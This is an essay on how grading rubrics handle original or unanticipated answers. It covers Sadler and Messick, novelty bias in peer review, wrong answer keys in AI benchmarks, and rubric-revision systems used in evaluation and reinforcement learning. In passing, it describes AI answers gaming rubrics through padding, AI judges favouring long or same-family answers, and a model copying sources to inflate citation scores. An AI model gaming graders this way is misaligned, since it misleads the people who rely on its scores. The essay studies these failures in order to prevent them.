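*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) discusses how university teachers grade work that has no single best answer, such as essays, designs and performances. Many teachers announce criteria before students begin, judge the work on each criterion, and combine the judgements, usually by adding points. Others judge the work as a whole and then explain the grade. Sadler calls these methods analytic and holistic grading, and argues that for many pieces of work the two would produce different grades even if nobody made a mistake.

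Academics whom Sadler consulted recognised that work they considered brilliant did not always rate as outstanding on every criterion, and that work that did well on every criterion could still seem mediocre. Sometimes they could not explain the difference. At other times they could name a quality that was crucial to their judgement but missing from the list of criteria. Sadler calls such a quality an emergent criterion, because the teacher becomes aware of it only while reading the work.

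A teacher who announces a fixed list of criteria in effect promises students that nothing else will count. A teacher who keeps that promise gives no credit for a quality that emerges in the work but isn't on the list. Some teachers instead adjust the ratings on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. The grade may then be right, but the student gets a false explanation of it.

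Examination boards' discretion clauses let markers give an unexpected method the same marks as equivalent work, but they do not provide extra marks for a merit that the scheme leaves out.

Adding criteria to a rubric would help only up to a point. Published essay rubrics commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such rubrics and could have added others. Some qualities are hard to put into words, and teachers learn to recognise them only through experience. Criteria can also interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and any pair might make a work better or worse than the separate ratings suggest.

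Adding up points can also rank a competent essay above a more original one. Suppose a rubric gives up to 10 points each for argument, evidence, structure, style and use of sources. An uneven essay with an idea that changes how the reader understands the question scores 9, 6, 6, 7 and 6, a total of 34. A competent essay with no ideas of its own scores 8 on everything, a total of 40. If the teacher adds originality as a sixth criterion and gives the first essay 10 and the second 4, both finish with 44, so even full marks for originality only produce a tie. Sadler describes a different rule, under which a work can earn the top grade by being outstanding on a single criterion. This rule would put the first essay ahead, but it would also let one disputed judgement decide the whole grade.

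Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a list of criteria is complete. Nobody should be able to find or create work that is clearly outstanding but does not excel on all the criteria, or work that is strong on all the criteria but not very good. A rubric that fails this test would give too little credit to the first kind of work or too much to the second. A department could look for examples of both before adopting a rubric.

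The argument does not cover tasks whose criteria include everything that matters. Sadler's example is a strategy for a class of problems, where the strategy has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. Complete olympiad proofs are similar, since elegance earns no points. Sadler shows that emergent criteria exist but does not count how often they would change a grade.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes the same fault more generally as construct underrepresentation. An assessment has this fault when it is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct, the ability or quality that examiners want to measure. By Messick's standard, nobody should get a low score because the assessment lacks something that would have let them show their competence.

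The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also depend on something outside the construct. For example, a test of subject knowledge may contain passages that are too hard for poor readers. A rubric can have both faults, such as when it gives no credit for a second valid method and also deducts points for unusual presentation.

Examiners have to define what they are assessing before they can tell whether a rubric leaves out part of it. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics wants students to develop. Similarly, a rubric for research proposals should probably cover originality, while a rubric for routine arithmetic need not.

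In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) apply Messick's idea to AI graders of creative writing. They argue that any finite set of criteria must leave out part of what makes such writing good, and report that their own detailed tree of criteria failed. They do not test how graders treat original stories with and without a rubric.

### Why graders still need a list

Unstated criteria leave room for inconsistency and favouritism. Sadler acknowledges that traditional holistic grading has a poor record. A teacher who has just read several excellent essays may mark an average one too harshly. Knowing that a student is diligent or cooperative can affect the grade, as can prejudice about race, ethnicity or gender. Teachers may also become more lenient or severe as they work through a large pile. Sadler adds that a list of criteria does not remove these problems, because teachers still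 have to judge each criterion.

Readers can disagree widely about the same paper. *To Tell the Truth* (2003), a chapter by Bob Broad on grading in university writing courses, describes a 1961 study in which Diederich, French and Carlton of the Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, collected grades on 300 papers from 53 readers in six fields. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades. The median correlation between readers was only 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is stronger evidence of disagreement than the spread in grades, much of which could come from a few eccentric readers among the 53.

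The three researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories, then reduced them to five factors: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Many later rubrics followed this pattern. Broad thinks the researchers drew the wrong lesson, because competent readers value different things. Traditional rubrics omit dozens of qualities that affect readers' judgements, such as tone and interest. But Broad grants that rubrics made grading faster, more consistent and less arbitrary, and helped schools assess real writing when they were under pressure to use multiple-choice grammar tests.

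AI graders also agree more when they share a rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models using a shared rubric gave answers the same scores as the most expensive models did, and differences between graders accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less. This consistency is valuable, but it does not show that the rubric is complete.

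A grader who wants to credit a quality the rubric doesn't list can reduce the risk of favouritism by naming that quality and looking for it in every answer. This amounts to revising the rubric after seeing the work, and takes more time than crediting one impressive answer.

### How experts judge novel work

Examiners could simply give experts more freedom if experts naturally recognised good new ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how experts judge novel research proposals. They worked with a US medical school on a competition that attracted 150 proposals, each about six pages long, on hormonal (endocrine) diseases. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring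 it.

Evaluators had no detailed rubric and answered only one question, rating a proposal's impact on "disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10. The results are therefore evidence about how experts react to novelty, not about how rubrics affect the way novelty is scored.

To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a trained librarian assign each proposal keywords from a standard medical vocabulary, about 12 on average. They then calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For example, 12 keywords form 66 pairs, so a proposal with 22 new pairs would have a novelty of one third. They converted these shares to percentiles.

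After adjusting for the topic, the author's publication record and features such as the number of references, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, slightly more than the standard deviation of all scores (about 2.6 points). The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among less novel proposals, slightly more novel ones tended to score higher.

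The estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the difference was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The adjusted estimate also uses only the 689 scores for which the researchers had enough information about the author. At about 14 scores per proposal, these cover roughly 49 proposals, which is few for so many adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their adjustments captured nearly all the relevant differences, and adding more barely changed the result. But they could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that the most novel proposals may really have been less promising on average.

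Boudreau and colleagues' finding about expertise is firmer, because they assigned evaluators at random. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal gave it about one point less than those whose research was furthest away. They suggest that specialists notice more faults. They found no sign that the penalty for novelty depended on how close the evaluator was to the subject, so choosing specialists would probably not remove the penalty.

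Other studies of research funding, reviewed in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), found that European Research Council selection penalised high-risk research and that a Swiss programme gave scientists with more novel work lower ratings and fewer awards.

Journals may treat novelty differently. *Is novel research worth doing?*, by Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, studied peer review at 49 journals. According to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), the data covered more than 27,000 manuscripts, and the more novel ones were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic. An earlier version of the paper measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list. At a leading life sciences journal, the most novel fifth of submissions were 18.5 percentage points more likely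 to be accepted than the least novel fifth. A middle-tier journal did not systematically favour or penalise novelty.

The contrast may arise because a manuscript contains results, while the reader of a proposal has to guess whether the idea will work. According to a news report by Wadley, Teplitskiy thinks the journals favoured novel research that was also well situated in the existing literature. An answer that departs further from what graders know might not do as well.

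A separate criterion for originality may not help much either. In 2022 and 2023, reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, rated the novelty of papers separately. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) took papers whose reviewers agreed on novelty and grouped them by that rating. The groups matched the accept-or-reject decision for 93.5% of papers on technical novelty and 97.0% on empirical novelty. Reviewers may have been rewarding novelty, or may have rated a paper's novelty highly because they liked the paper. In the second case, points for originality would mostly count the reviewer's overall opinion twice.

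None of these studies compares graders with and without a rubric. Yu and colleagues came closer by using flexible and fixed rubrics, but they applied them to calculus quizzes, where an uncommon method is not necessarily original. No direct experiment on original answers seems to exist. One would first need a separate panel to identify answers that are both original and good. Other graders, randomly assigned to use a rubric or not, could then score these answers together with original but bad ones. The bad answers are needed to show whether one group of graders recognizes originality better or is just more generous.

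### Answers that correct the authors

A rubric contains only what its authors know. An answer earns no points for a sound consideration they didn't think of. An answer that corrects one of their mistakes may lose points, while one that repeats the mistake gains them.

Mistakes in an answer key can put a perfect solver behind a weaker one. Suppose a test's authors write a key that is right on 94 of 100 questions and wrong on 6. A perfect solver scores 94. A solver who answers 92 questions correctly and makes the same 6 mistakes as the authors scores 98, despite knowing less than they do. The example is extreme, but models and authors who learned from the same textbooks may well share some mistakes.

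Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *TheoPhysEval* with a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. World experts contributed the problems, and an expert in the relevant area could solve a typical one without AI in about a day or less. Most apply known techniques to a new case. For example, one adapts a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one.

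Graders looked only at final answers. Chandra and colleagues turned formulas into numerical answers to avoid disputes about equivalent formulas, giving agents a value for each relevant quantity and for some irrelevant ones. This prevents a valid answer from losing marks for its form, but it does not help if the expert's number is wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, at first seemed to have failed several problems. Chandra and colleagues looked more closely, consulted the experts, and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers were right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50 (98%). Chandra and colleagues do not say how many solutions were corrected. If there were three, for example, Astra would have scored 92% without the corrections.

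The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues also found wrong reference answers, but many of its questions came from existing exercises and examinations. In *TheoPhysEval*, specialists wrote problems in their own areas and still made mistakes that Astra avoided. In both, wrong reference answers that the model happened to match may have gone unnoticed.

A strong solver can be wrong when it disagrees with the reference, so a disagreement is only a reason to check who is right. Without web search, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible. A grader who took Astra's word would have given credit for these answers.

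No agent solved the one remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem's author knew more than the solver, and that the solution involves some play on the terms in the question. The failure may therefore reflect difficulty guessing the author's intention as much as difficulty with physics.

Experts initially misjudged a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Many commentators thought the move, AlphaGo's 37th, looked like a mistake, and AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person choosing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. A rubric based on how professionals normally played would probably have given it few points. The win gave players a good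 reason to reconsider their first opinion, though it does not prove that the move was the best available.

In medicine, the evidence for such a ceiling is weaker. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians to score AI models' answers to health questions. OpenAI also had physicians write answers, some starting from models' answers. The physicians improved on answers from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. This suggests that they could no longer raise the scores, but it does not show that the newer answers contained sound advice that the criteria missed. To find out, researchers would have to check whether clinical trials or patients' outcomes support the advice that lost points or earned none.

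Having a language model write the rubric does not remove the limit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, warns that poor generated rubrics may do more harm than no rubric, and that giving the model more computation to write them does not solve the problem.

### Checking an answer without relying on the rubric

Graders who suspect that an answer goes beyond the rubric need some other way to judge it. The table compares four possibilities.

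| Method | What it can establish | Partial credit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | A precisely stated theorem is true | Only for finished parts, whose value someone must judge | The theorem may not be the intended one |
| Experiment or execution | The answer works in the cases tried | Yes, if success comes in degrees | It may fail in other cases |
| Fresh derivation by experts | Experts reach the same result independently | Yes | Suitable experts are scarce and can share a mistake |
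| Side-by-side comparison | Judges prefer one answer to another | A ranking, but no fixed points | Judges may prefer a wrong answer |

In formal proof checking, a person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The program does not compare the proof with a reference solution, so an unexpected method is no disadvantage. This matters most for open problems, which have no reference solution. Chandra and colleagues mention two that AI agents solved in 2026: the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture", about connected clusters in random networks. Both solutions have formal proofs. For some other problems, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise, so a check that does not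 depend on their judgement is especially useful.

People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the original problem. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. The assumptions also have to match. A theorem about a fluid under an outside force differs from one about a fluid without such a force, and Lean will accept a correct proof of either.

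Proof checking is less useful for marking unfinished work. The program can confirm that a contestant has proved a lemma, but it cannot judge how close the lemma comes to solving the problem. Someone like an olympiad's problem captain has to decide that. The program also cannot check a proof in ordinary language until someone has translated it into a formal language, and a failed translation does not show that the argument is wrong. It does not distinguish an elegant proof from a laborious one either, so it cannot help assess the qualities that concern Sadler.

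Experiments and program runs can show that an idea works even if no expert understands why. They suit the tasks that Sadler sets aside, where success is measurable. They also allow partial credit, because one program can be faster than another or solve more cases. But they cover only the cases that somebody tries, and software tests can reject valid programs or accept faulty ones.

For research, the results may also come too late to help a grader. Boudreau and colleagues note that a proposal's true quality can be hard to establish even after the research is done. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) summarises a paper by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, who warn that a quicker measure, short-term citation counts, may miss the value of novel research.

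Experts can instead work out the answer again. They can also give partial credit by finding the first mistake and judging the rest of the work, which is impossible when only the final answer is checked. In *TheoPhysEval*, the model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through to later answers. An expert who read the working could have deducted points for the error once and credited correct reasoning that followed it. First Proof, a similar challenge in mathematics, does have people assess whole proofs.

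Deriving an answer afresh takes a long time. One author of the earlier paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation for the black hole problem. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents, the few other experts who could have solved it would have needed several days. They also doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

The derivation may not be independent either. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so they and the agents could have made the same mistake. An expert who knows the agent's answer may also look for a way to reach it. Experts would reduce this second risk by outlining their own approach first, as some of the physics auditors did.

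Side-by-side comparison is the most open of the four methods. A judge sees two answers and chooses the better one, without having to explain the choice in terms of preset criteria. The judge can therefore reward a quality that nobody had listed. Statisticians can turn many such choices into a scale. In a common model, each answer has a strength *s*, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

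*P*(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win 75% of their comparisons. The model finds the strengths that best fit all the judges' choices. A set of 100 answers has 4,950 possible pairs, but judges need to compare only some of them.

The scale shows which answers judges prefer, not which are correct, so one answer wins even when both in a pair are wrong. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* mentions reports that AI judges comparing pairs of answers favour longer answers and those from their own model family. Judges also need to understand the problem. In *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o was much less reliable at choosing between two answers when it could not answer the question itself.

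Comparing answers is more useful for essays and designs than for technical problems the judges cannot solve, because judges can appreciate a good idea in an essay or design even if they would not have had it themselves. Many professionals would probably have chosen a conventional move over AlphaGo's 37th if they had been asked to compare the two before the game was over.

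## Revising a rubric after comparing real solutions

Comparing answers side by side can show what is wrong with a rubric. If two answers differ in a way that matters but get the same score, the rubric probably lacks a criterion. If several sound answers fail the same criterion, that criterion may be flawed. Examiners look for such cases in real scripts at standardisation meetings, and some AI developers now use language models to look for them.

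### How RubricCraft works

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, describe a system built at Microsoft for tasks that produce a file, such as a spreadsheet or a report. It starts with a rubric that a person or a language model has written, and then works as follows:

1. Several AI agents attempt the task independently. They use different models and settings, because attempts that are all good or all bad reveal little about the rubric.
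2. An AI grader scores every attempt on every criterion and cites evidence from the file for each verdict.
3. An analyser looks for criteria that sound attempts fail, and for differences between attempts that no criterion covers.
4. A fixer rewrites, adds, merges or deletes criteria, keeping the total number of points the same.
5. The grader scores the same attempts again. Because the attempts have not changed, a change in score comes from the new rubric or from the grader's own inconsistency.
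6. The process repeats until the analyser accepts the rubric or the rounds run out. The system then freezes the rubric, and later evaluations need only one round of grading.

Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task. A user wants a Total column added to the Q3 sheet of a sales workbook and the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric has three criteria, and three agents attempt the task.

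| Criterion | Attempt 1: formulas | Attempt 2: pasted numbers | Attempt 3: formulas, plus a restyled heading on another sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Q3 sheet has a Total column | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Each total is the sum of that row's months | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No other sheet is modified | Pass | Pass | Unclear |

Attempts 1 and 2 get the same score, but the totals in attempt 2 will not update if someone corrects a monthly figure, so the fixer adds a criterion to distinguish them. The fixer also has to state whether restyling a heading counts as modifying a sheet, because otherwise the score for attempt 3 depends on the grader.

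The new criterion needs careful wording. "Uses the SUM function" would penalise a solver who adds the cells with plus signs, whereas "the totals update when a monthly figure changes" allows both methods. The user did not explicitly ask for the SUM function or for totals that update, so someone has to decide whether the task implies that they should.

A criterion with a high failure rate may still be fair, because the attempts may all be poor. The analyser therefore has to reexamine the evidence for each failure. A criterion that every attempt passes can also be worth keeping if it checks for something essential.

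### What the test found

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the system on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheets. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 produced 777 outputs. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a simple rubric for each task from the prompt and the original workbook. The same AI grader applied both sets of rubrics.

The benchmark's own checker compares cells with a reference workbook. Hasanbeig and colleagues counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to change matched the reference, and as nearly complete if at least 95% did.

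| Error | Outputs | RubricCraft | Simple rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a wrong output | 312 | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Failing an output that the benchmark accepts | 190 | 0% | 2.6% |
| Failing a nearly complete output | 331 | 2.4% | 6.6% |

RubricCraft did better on both over-crediting and under-crediting, but these results provide little evidence about the effect of comparing varied attempts. The system built the rubrics in this table from a single attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, and each round of repair used a fresh attempt instead of re-scoring the old one. It also had the differences between the original workbook and the reference workbook, which the simple rubric's author lacked.

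Another test separated the effect of the first draft from that of repair. The grader scored GPT-6 Astra's outputs on 242 tasks three times with each of four rubrics.

| Rubric | Share of 105 wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|
| Simple rubric | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first draft | 32.7% |
| Draft repaired using one attempt | 32.1% |
| Draft repaired using three models' attempts | 40.6% |

Almost all the improvement was already present in the first draft. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute it to the instructions for writing rubrics and the information from the reference workbook. Letting the grader see computed values also mattered much more than repair. The agents had saved their workbooks without these values, and recalculating the workbooks before grading reduced, by 16 to 18 percentage points, the share of wrong outputs that RubricCraft's rubrics passed.

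In one case, a well-worded criterion credited an unanticipated solution. The task was to correct a workbook about a company buyout, including any typed-in numbers that should have been formulas. A model replaced the typed value 0.053 with a link to a cell that calculates it as 0.018 + 0.035. The benchmark's checker counted this among 46 unwanted changes and failed the output. But RubricCraft's rubric gave it full marks under a criterion stating that "equivalent live-link formulas are acceptable".

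### When all the solvers make the same mistake

Attempts by three models led the system to change 29 of the 259 rubrics. It had accepted 20 of those 29 unchanged when it used only one attempt. AI agents audited 19 of these 20 changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 regressions. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

On the tasks where only varied attempts had led to repairs, the share of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs that passed rose from 11% to 61%. Part of this rise is a correction, because outputs were counted as wrong when they differed from the reference, which was often wrong itself. But some repairs made the rubrics worse, for example by making them accept a mistake that all three solvers had made.

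Suppose three solvers add up a column that already contains a subtotal, so they count some sales twice. All three fail the criterion that gives the correct total. The analyser's input shows that every attempt fails this criterion and that all three agree on another number. If the analyser classifies the criterion as unfair, the fixer replaces the correct total with the inflated one. The grader then re-scores the same attempts and they all pass, which seems to confirm the repair.

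When every solver fails a criterion, the chance that the criterion is wrong depends on how often solvers make mistakes together. In a hypothetical set of criteria, 5% are wrong, and all three solvers fail 70% of those. Each solver fails 20% of the sound criteria. If those mistakes are independent, all three fail a sound criterion 0.8% of the time, and a criterion that all three fail is wrong about 82% of the time. But if shared mistakes make all three fail 10% of the sound criteria, a criterion that all three fail is wrong only about 27% of the time.

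Agreement between models is therefore a good reason to recheck a reference, as Hasanbeig and colleagues recommend, but not enough to overrule it. The audit has the same weakness as the repairs, because the AI agents that carried it out might have classified a regression as an improvement if they shared the solvers' misunderstanding. The system also repaired the rubrics using the same outputs they were later used to grade, so the test does not show how well the repaired rubrics would work on new attempts.

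### Authors who revise their answers

People made the final decisions at a workshop in Leipzig in May 2026. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with definite answers, most of them during the workshop. A contributor entered a question and its answer, and five language models then attempted the question. If no more than three models matched the answer, the contributor could write a full solution.

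Many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. They found other mistakes when they wrote out the solutions. They could also see and discuss one another's questions, which led to more corrections.

A language model then reviewed the collection and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. After discussions with the authors, the organisers revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed 3. During later tests, the authors corrected four more answers. In three cases they adopted GPT-5.5 Pro's answer. In the fourth they chose a different one, so automatically accepting the model's answer would have left that question with a wrong answer.

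The rule for accepting questions may have let in some with wrong reference answers. Such a question looks hard because models that solve it correctly appear to fail. The review of questions that no model had solved would catch some of these mistakes, but not those where a model happened to give the same wrong answer.

Stump and colleagues compare their corrections with those made to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. After an AI-assisted review, Epoch AI revised 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors.

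### Rubrics that change during training

Developers also use rubrics to train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The model may start to produce good or bad answers that the rubric's authors did not anticipate.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria to a human-written rubric during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model being trained and one from an earlier version of it. It turns differences the rubric does not cover into new weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are merged.

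Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any answer that mentions that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. This is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but they treat it as a strength that the rubric overlooks. A criterion based on this difference would reward a false statement, so anyone who revises a rubric by comparing answers still needs to check the chemistry.

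The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of another model, its win rate was 46.4% after training with human-written rubrics alone and 55.0% with the added criteria. After correcting for judges' preference for longer answers, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain may have come from length. On expert questions scored with fixed human-written rubrics, the model's average score rose from 39.2 to 41.5. These rubrics contained none of the added criteria, so this gain did not come simply from learning the criteria used in the test.

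For *DR Tulu* (2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues trained a model to search the web and write research reports. Before training, a language model searched for relevant sources and wrote criteria that stayed in use throughout. During training, it read the trained model's latest answers and added positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for bad behavior, such as copying sources word for word to make citations more accurate. Without these additions, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower.

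The system drops added criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those that separate answers the most. This is efficient, because the model cannot learn from identical scores which answer to imitate. But a criterion tied to one method also separates answers well if half of them use another method, so this rule could keep criteria that penalise unanticipated solutions. Neither study reports whether sound answers by unusual methods gained or lost credit.

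*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of one revision by training the same partly trained model for 20 more steps with either the original rubric or a revised one. The revised rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) similarly found that a fixed rubric gradually stopped covering an AI agent's current failures as the agent improved.

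### Writing criteria that admit other methods

Rubric writers can prevent some revisions by writing better criteria from the start. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) used experts' comments on 85 rubrics to develop RIFT, a list of nine ways rubrics fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words such as "clear" have no stated meaning |
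| Ungrounded verification | Graders must check a fact but have no answer, source or procedure |
| Non-atomic | One item combines several requirements without a rule for partial credit |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires |
| Rigid | An item is stricter or narrower than the task |
| Redundant criteria | Several items score the same thing |
| Hackability | An answer can earn top marks through padding or other superficial features |
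| Misaligned | An item grades something the task did not ask for |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor requirements can outweigh essential ones |

A criterion tied to one method is rigid. For a task that asks for Python code to read a CSV file, Aich and colleagues recommend giving points for reading the file correctly and for handling commas inside quotation marks, without requiring a particular library. A strict criterion is acceptable if the task requires it.

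They also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. However, AI personas judged which criteria were essential, so this result shows that the experts' weights differed from a language model's judgments, and either could be wrong.

The item about a lemma in the USA Mathematical Olympiad scheme shows how to rewrite a rigid criterion:

| Version | Criterion |
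|---|---|
| Original | 2 points for a complete proof of the lemma by Rolle's theorem or by Descartes' rule of signs |
| Rewritten | 2 points for a complete proof that a polynomial with two zero coefficients side by side cannot have only real and distinct roots. Rolle's theorem and Descartes' rule of signs are examples, and any other sound argument earns the same points. Naming a theorem without applying it earns nothing. |

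A contestant could also prove the lemma with Newton's inequalities, which relate neighbouring coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are all real. This proof earns 2 points under the new wording but might earn none on a literal reading of the original. The change does not help a contestant whose proof avoids the lemma, so the scheme also needs a separate list for such proofs or a rule that any complete proof earns 7 points.

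There is little direct evidence that stating the result makes grading fairer, and the milestones that Mahdavi and colleagues tested support the idea only weakly. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) shows a limit of writing detailed items in advance. In this study, an AI grader assessed engineering answers using a list of yes-or-no questions, and 13.2% of its discrepancies with the researchers involved valid methods that the questions did not cover. The researchers also found it hard to apply the questions to very different solutions.

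#### Testing whether a criterion is necessary

Rubric authors can test a criterion by trying to write an excellent answer that fails it. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) automate this test in *Rubrics on Trial*. In their example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning.

If a language model removes the two steps from an answer that meets the criterion, only "29" remains. This is worse than the original, so the criterion seems useful. But the model can also write a new answer that reaches 29 in one step, by noting that it is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding another step does not improve this answer, so the criterion is unnecessary. Yang and colleagues keep a criterion only if meeting it improves the answer in both comparisons.

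Comparing answers is also a better way to judge rubrics than reading them. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked two language models which version was better. When the models read the rubrics, they were right in 15% to 72% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. When they compared answers written to satisfy each version, they were right in 65% to 91%. The test covered harmful criteria in general, so it does not show how reliably comparing answers detects criteria that are too narrow.

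Aich and colleagues found a similar weakness in reviewing a rubric only by reading it. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of rubrics, some of which they had deliberately damaged, and asked it to name the fault, if any. It was right in 56.7% of cases, but recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. An author who relied on such a review would get many false alarms.

#### Examples and alternative approaches

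Examples make a criterion easier to apply, but graders may treat them as a complete list. The rewritten lemma item avoids this by calling the two theorems examples. No study appears to have tested whether labeling them as examples makes a difference. The closest evidence comes from Bramley, who found mixed results for notes such as "also accept", and from the buyout workbook, where similar wording led the grader to accept an equivalent formula.

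Several developers explicitly label alternative methods. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for legal answers, recommends separate paths for alternative solutions, like the lists olympiads use. It also recommends judging later steps by the candidate's own earlier decision, so that candidates do not lose marks twice for one mistake.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses another design, with separate items for suggested steps, common mistakes, the final answer and a bonus for a valid alternative approach. This design fully credits an alternative only if the bonus makes up for the points lost on skipped steps. If the suggested steps are worth 6 points and the bonus is worth 2, a valid alternative that skips all of those steps still loses 4 points.

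#### Listing errors instead of good answers

Some tasks have too many valid answers to list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a method by Ikezogwo and colleagues that counts errors instead, on the grounds that mistakes often vary less than good answers.

For example, a user might ask for seven dinners for a family with a nut allergy and a budget of £60. Nobody could list every good menu, but a rubric can deduct points for including nuts, exceeding the budget or repeating a dish. It must also require seven dinners, because an empty page has none of these errors. A menu with an error that nobody foresaw will still get too many points.

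The survey reports no figures on whether error counting treats unusual answers more fairly. It cites a legal benchmark, JudgmentBench, on which side-by-side comparison recovered the ranking of answers with a rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for a rubric. For such legal work, comparing whole answers may therefore be more useful than rewriting individual criteria.

### What revision costs

Building a RubricCraft rubric took an average of 13.9 model requests and 575,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task. Revising the rubric later may take more work than building it, because graders must, in fairness, re-score earlier answers whenever a revision could affect them. If a developer has not stored the answers, the solvers have to attempt the tasks again, which may produce different results.

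Scores from different versions of a rubric are not comparable unless the old answers are re-scored with the new version. Suppose model A scores 70% with version 1 of a rubric, and a newer model, B, scores 78% with version 2. If A's stored answers score 75% with version 2, B leads by only 3 points, and the revision accounts for the other 5. Evaluators should report the rubric version with each published score, and *SoK* recommends keeping numbered versions for legal grading.

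Re-scoring does not remove every bias. If A's rejected answers prompted all the revisions, version 2 may credit A's unusual methods but not B's. Developers can reduce this bias by collecting answers from several solvers and testing the revised rubric on answers that played no part in the revision. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a reviewing agent that compares an answer's results under the old and new criteria and rejects changes that would exclude valid answers.

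Comparisons over time can also fail for reasons unrelated to the rubric. On the Leipzig questions, the best result in a single run rose from 44 in May to 91 in September, but the later models could search the web and run programs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without a code-running tool and 90 with one and a higher effort setting. Stump and colleagues therefore treat the dated series of evaluations, rather than a single score, as their result.

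Changing the rubric during training matters less for comparability, because the model learns from differences between answers to the same prompt at the same step. The greater risk is that the criteria drift toward whatever the current model produces. Rezaei and colleagues instruct their language model to base every new criterion on one of the answers and not to use its own knowledge, so a good approach that never appears in the answers cannot enter the rubric. *DR Tulu* partly avoids this limit because its criteria also draw on web searches.

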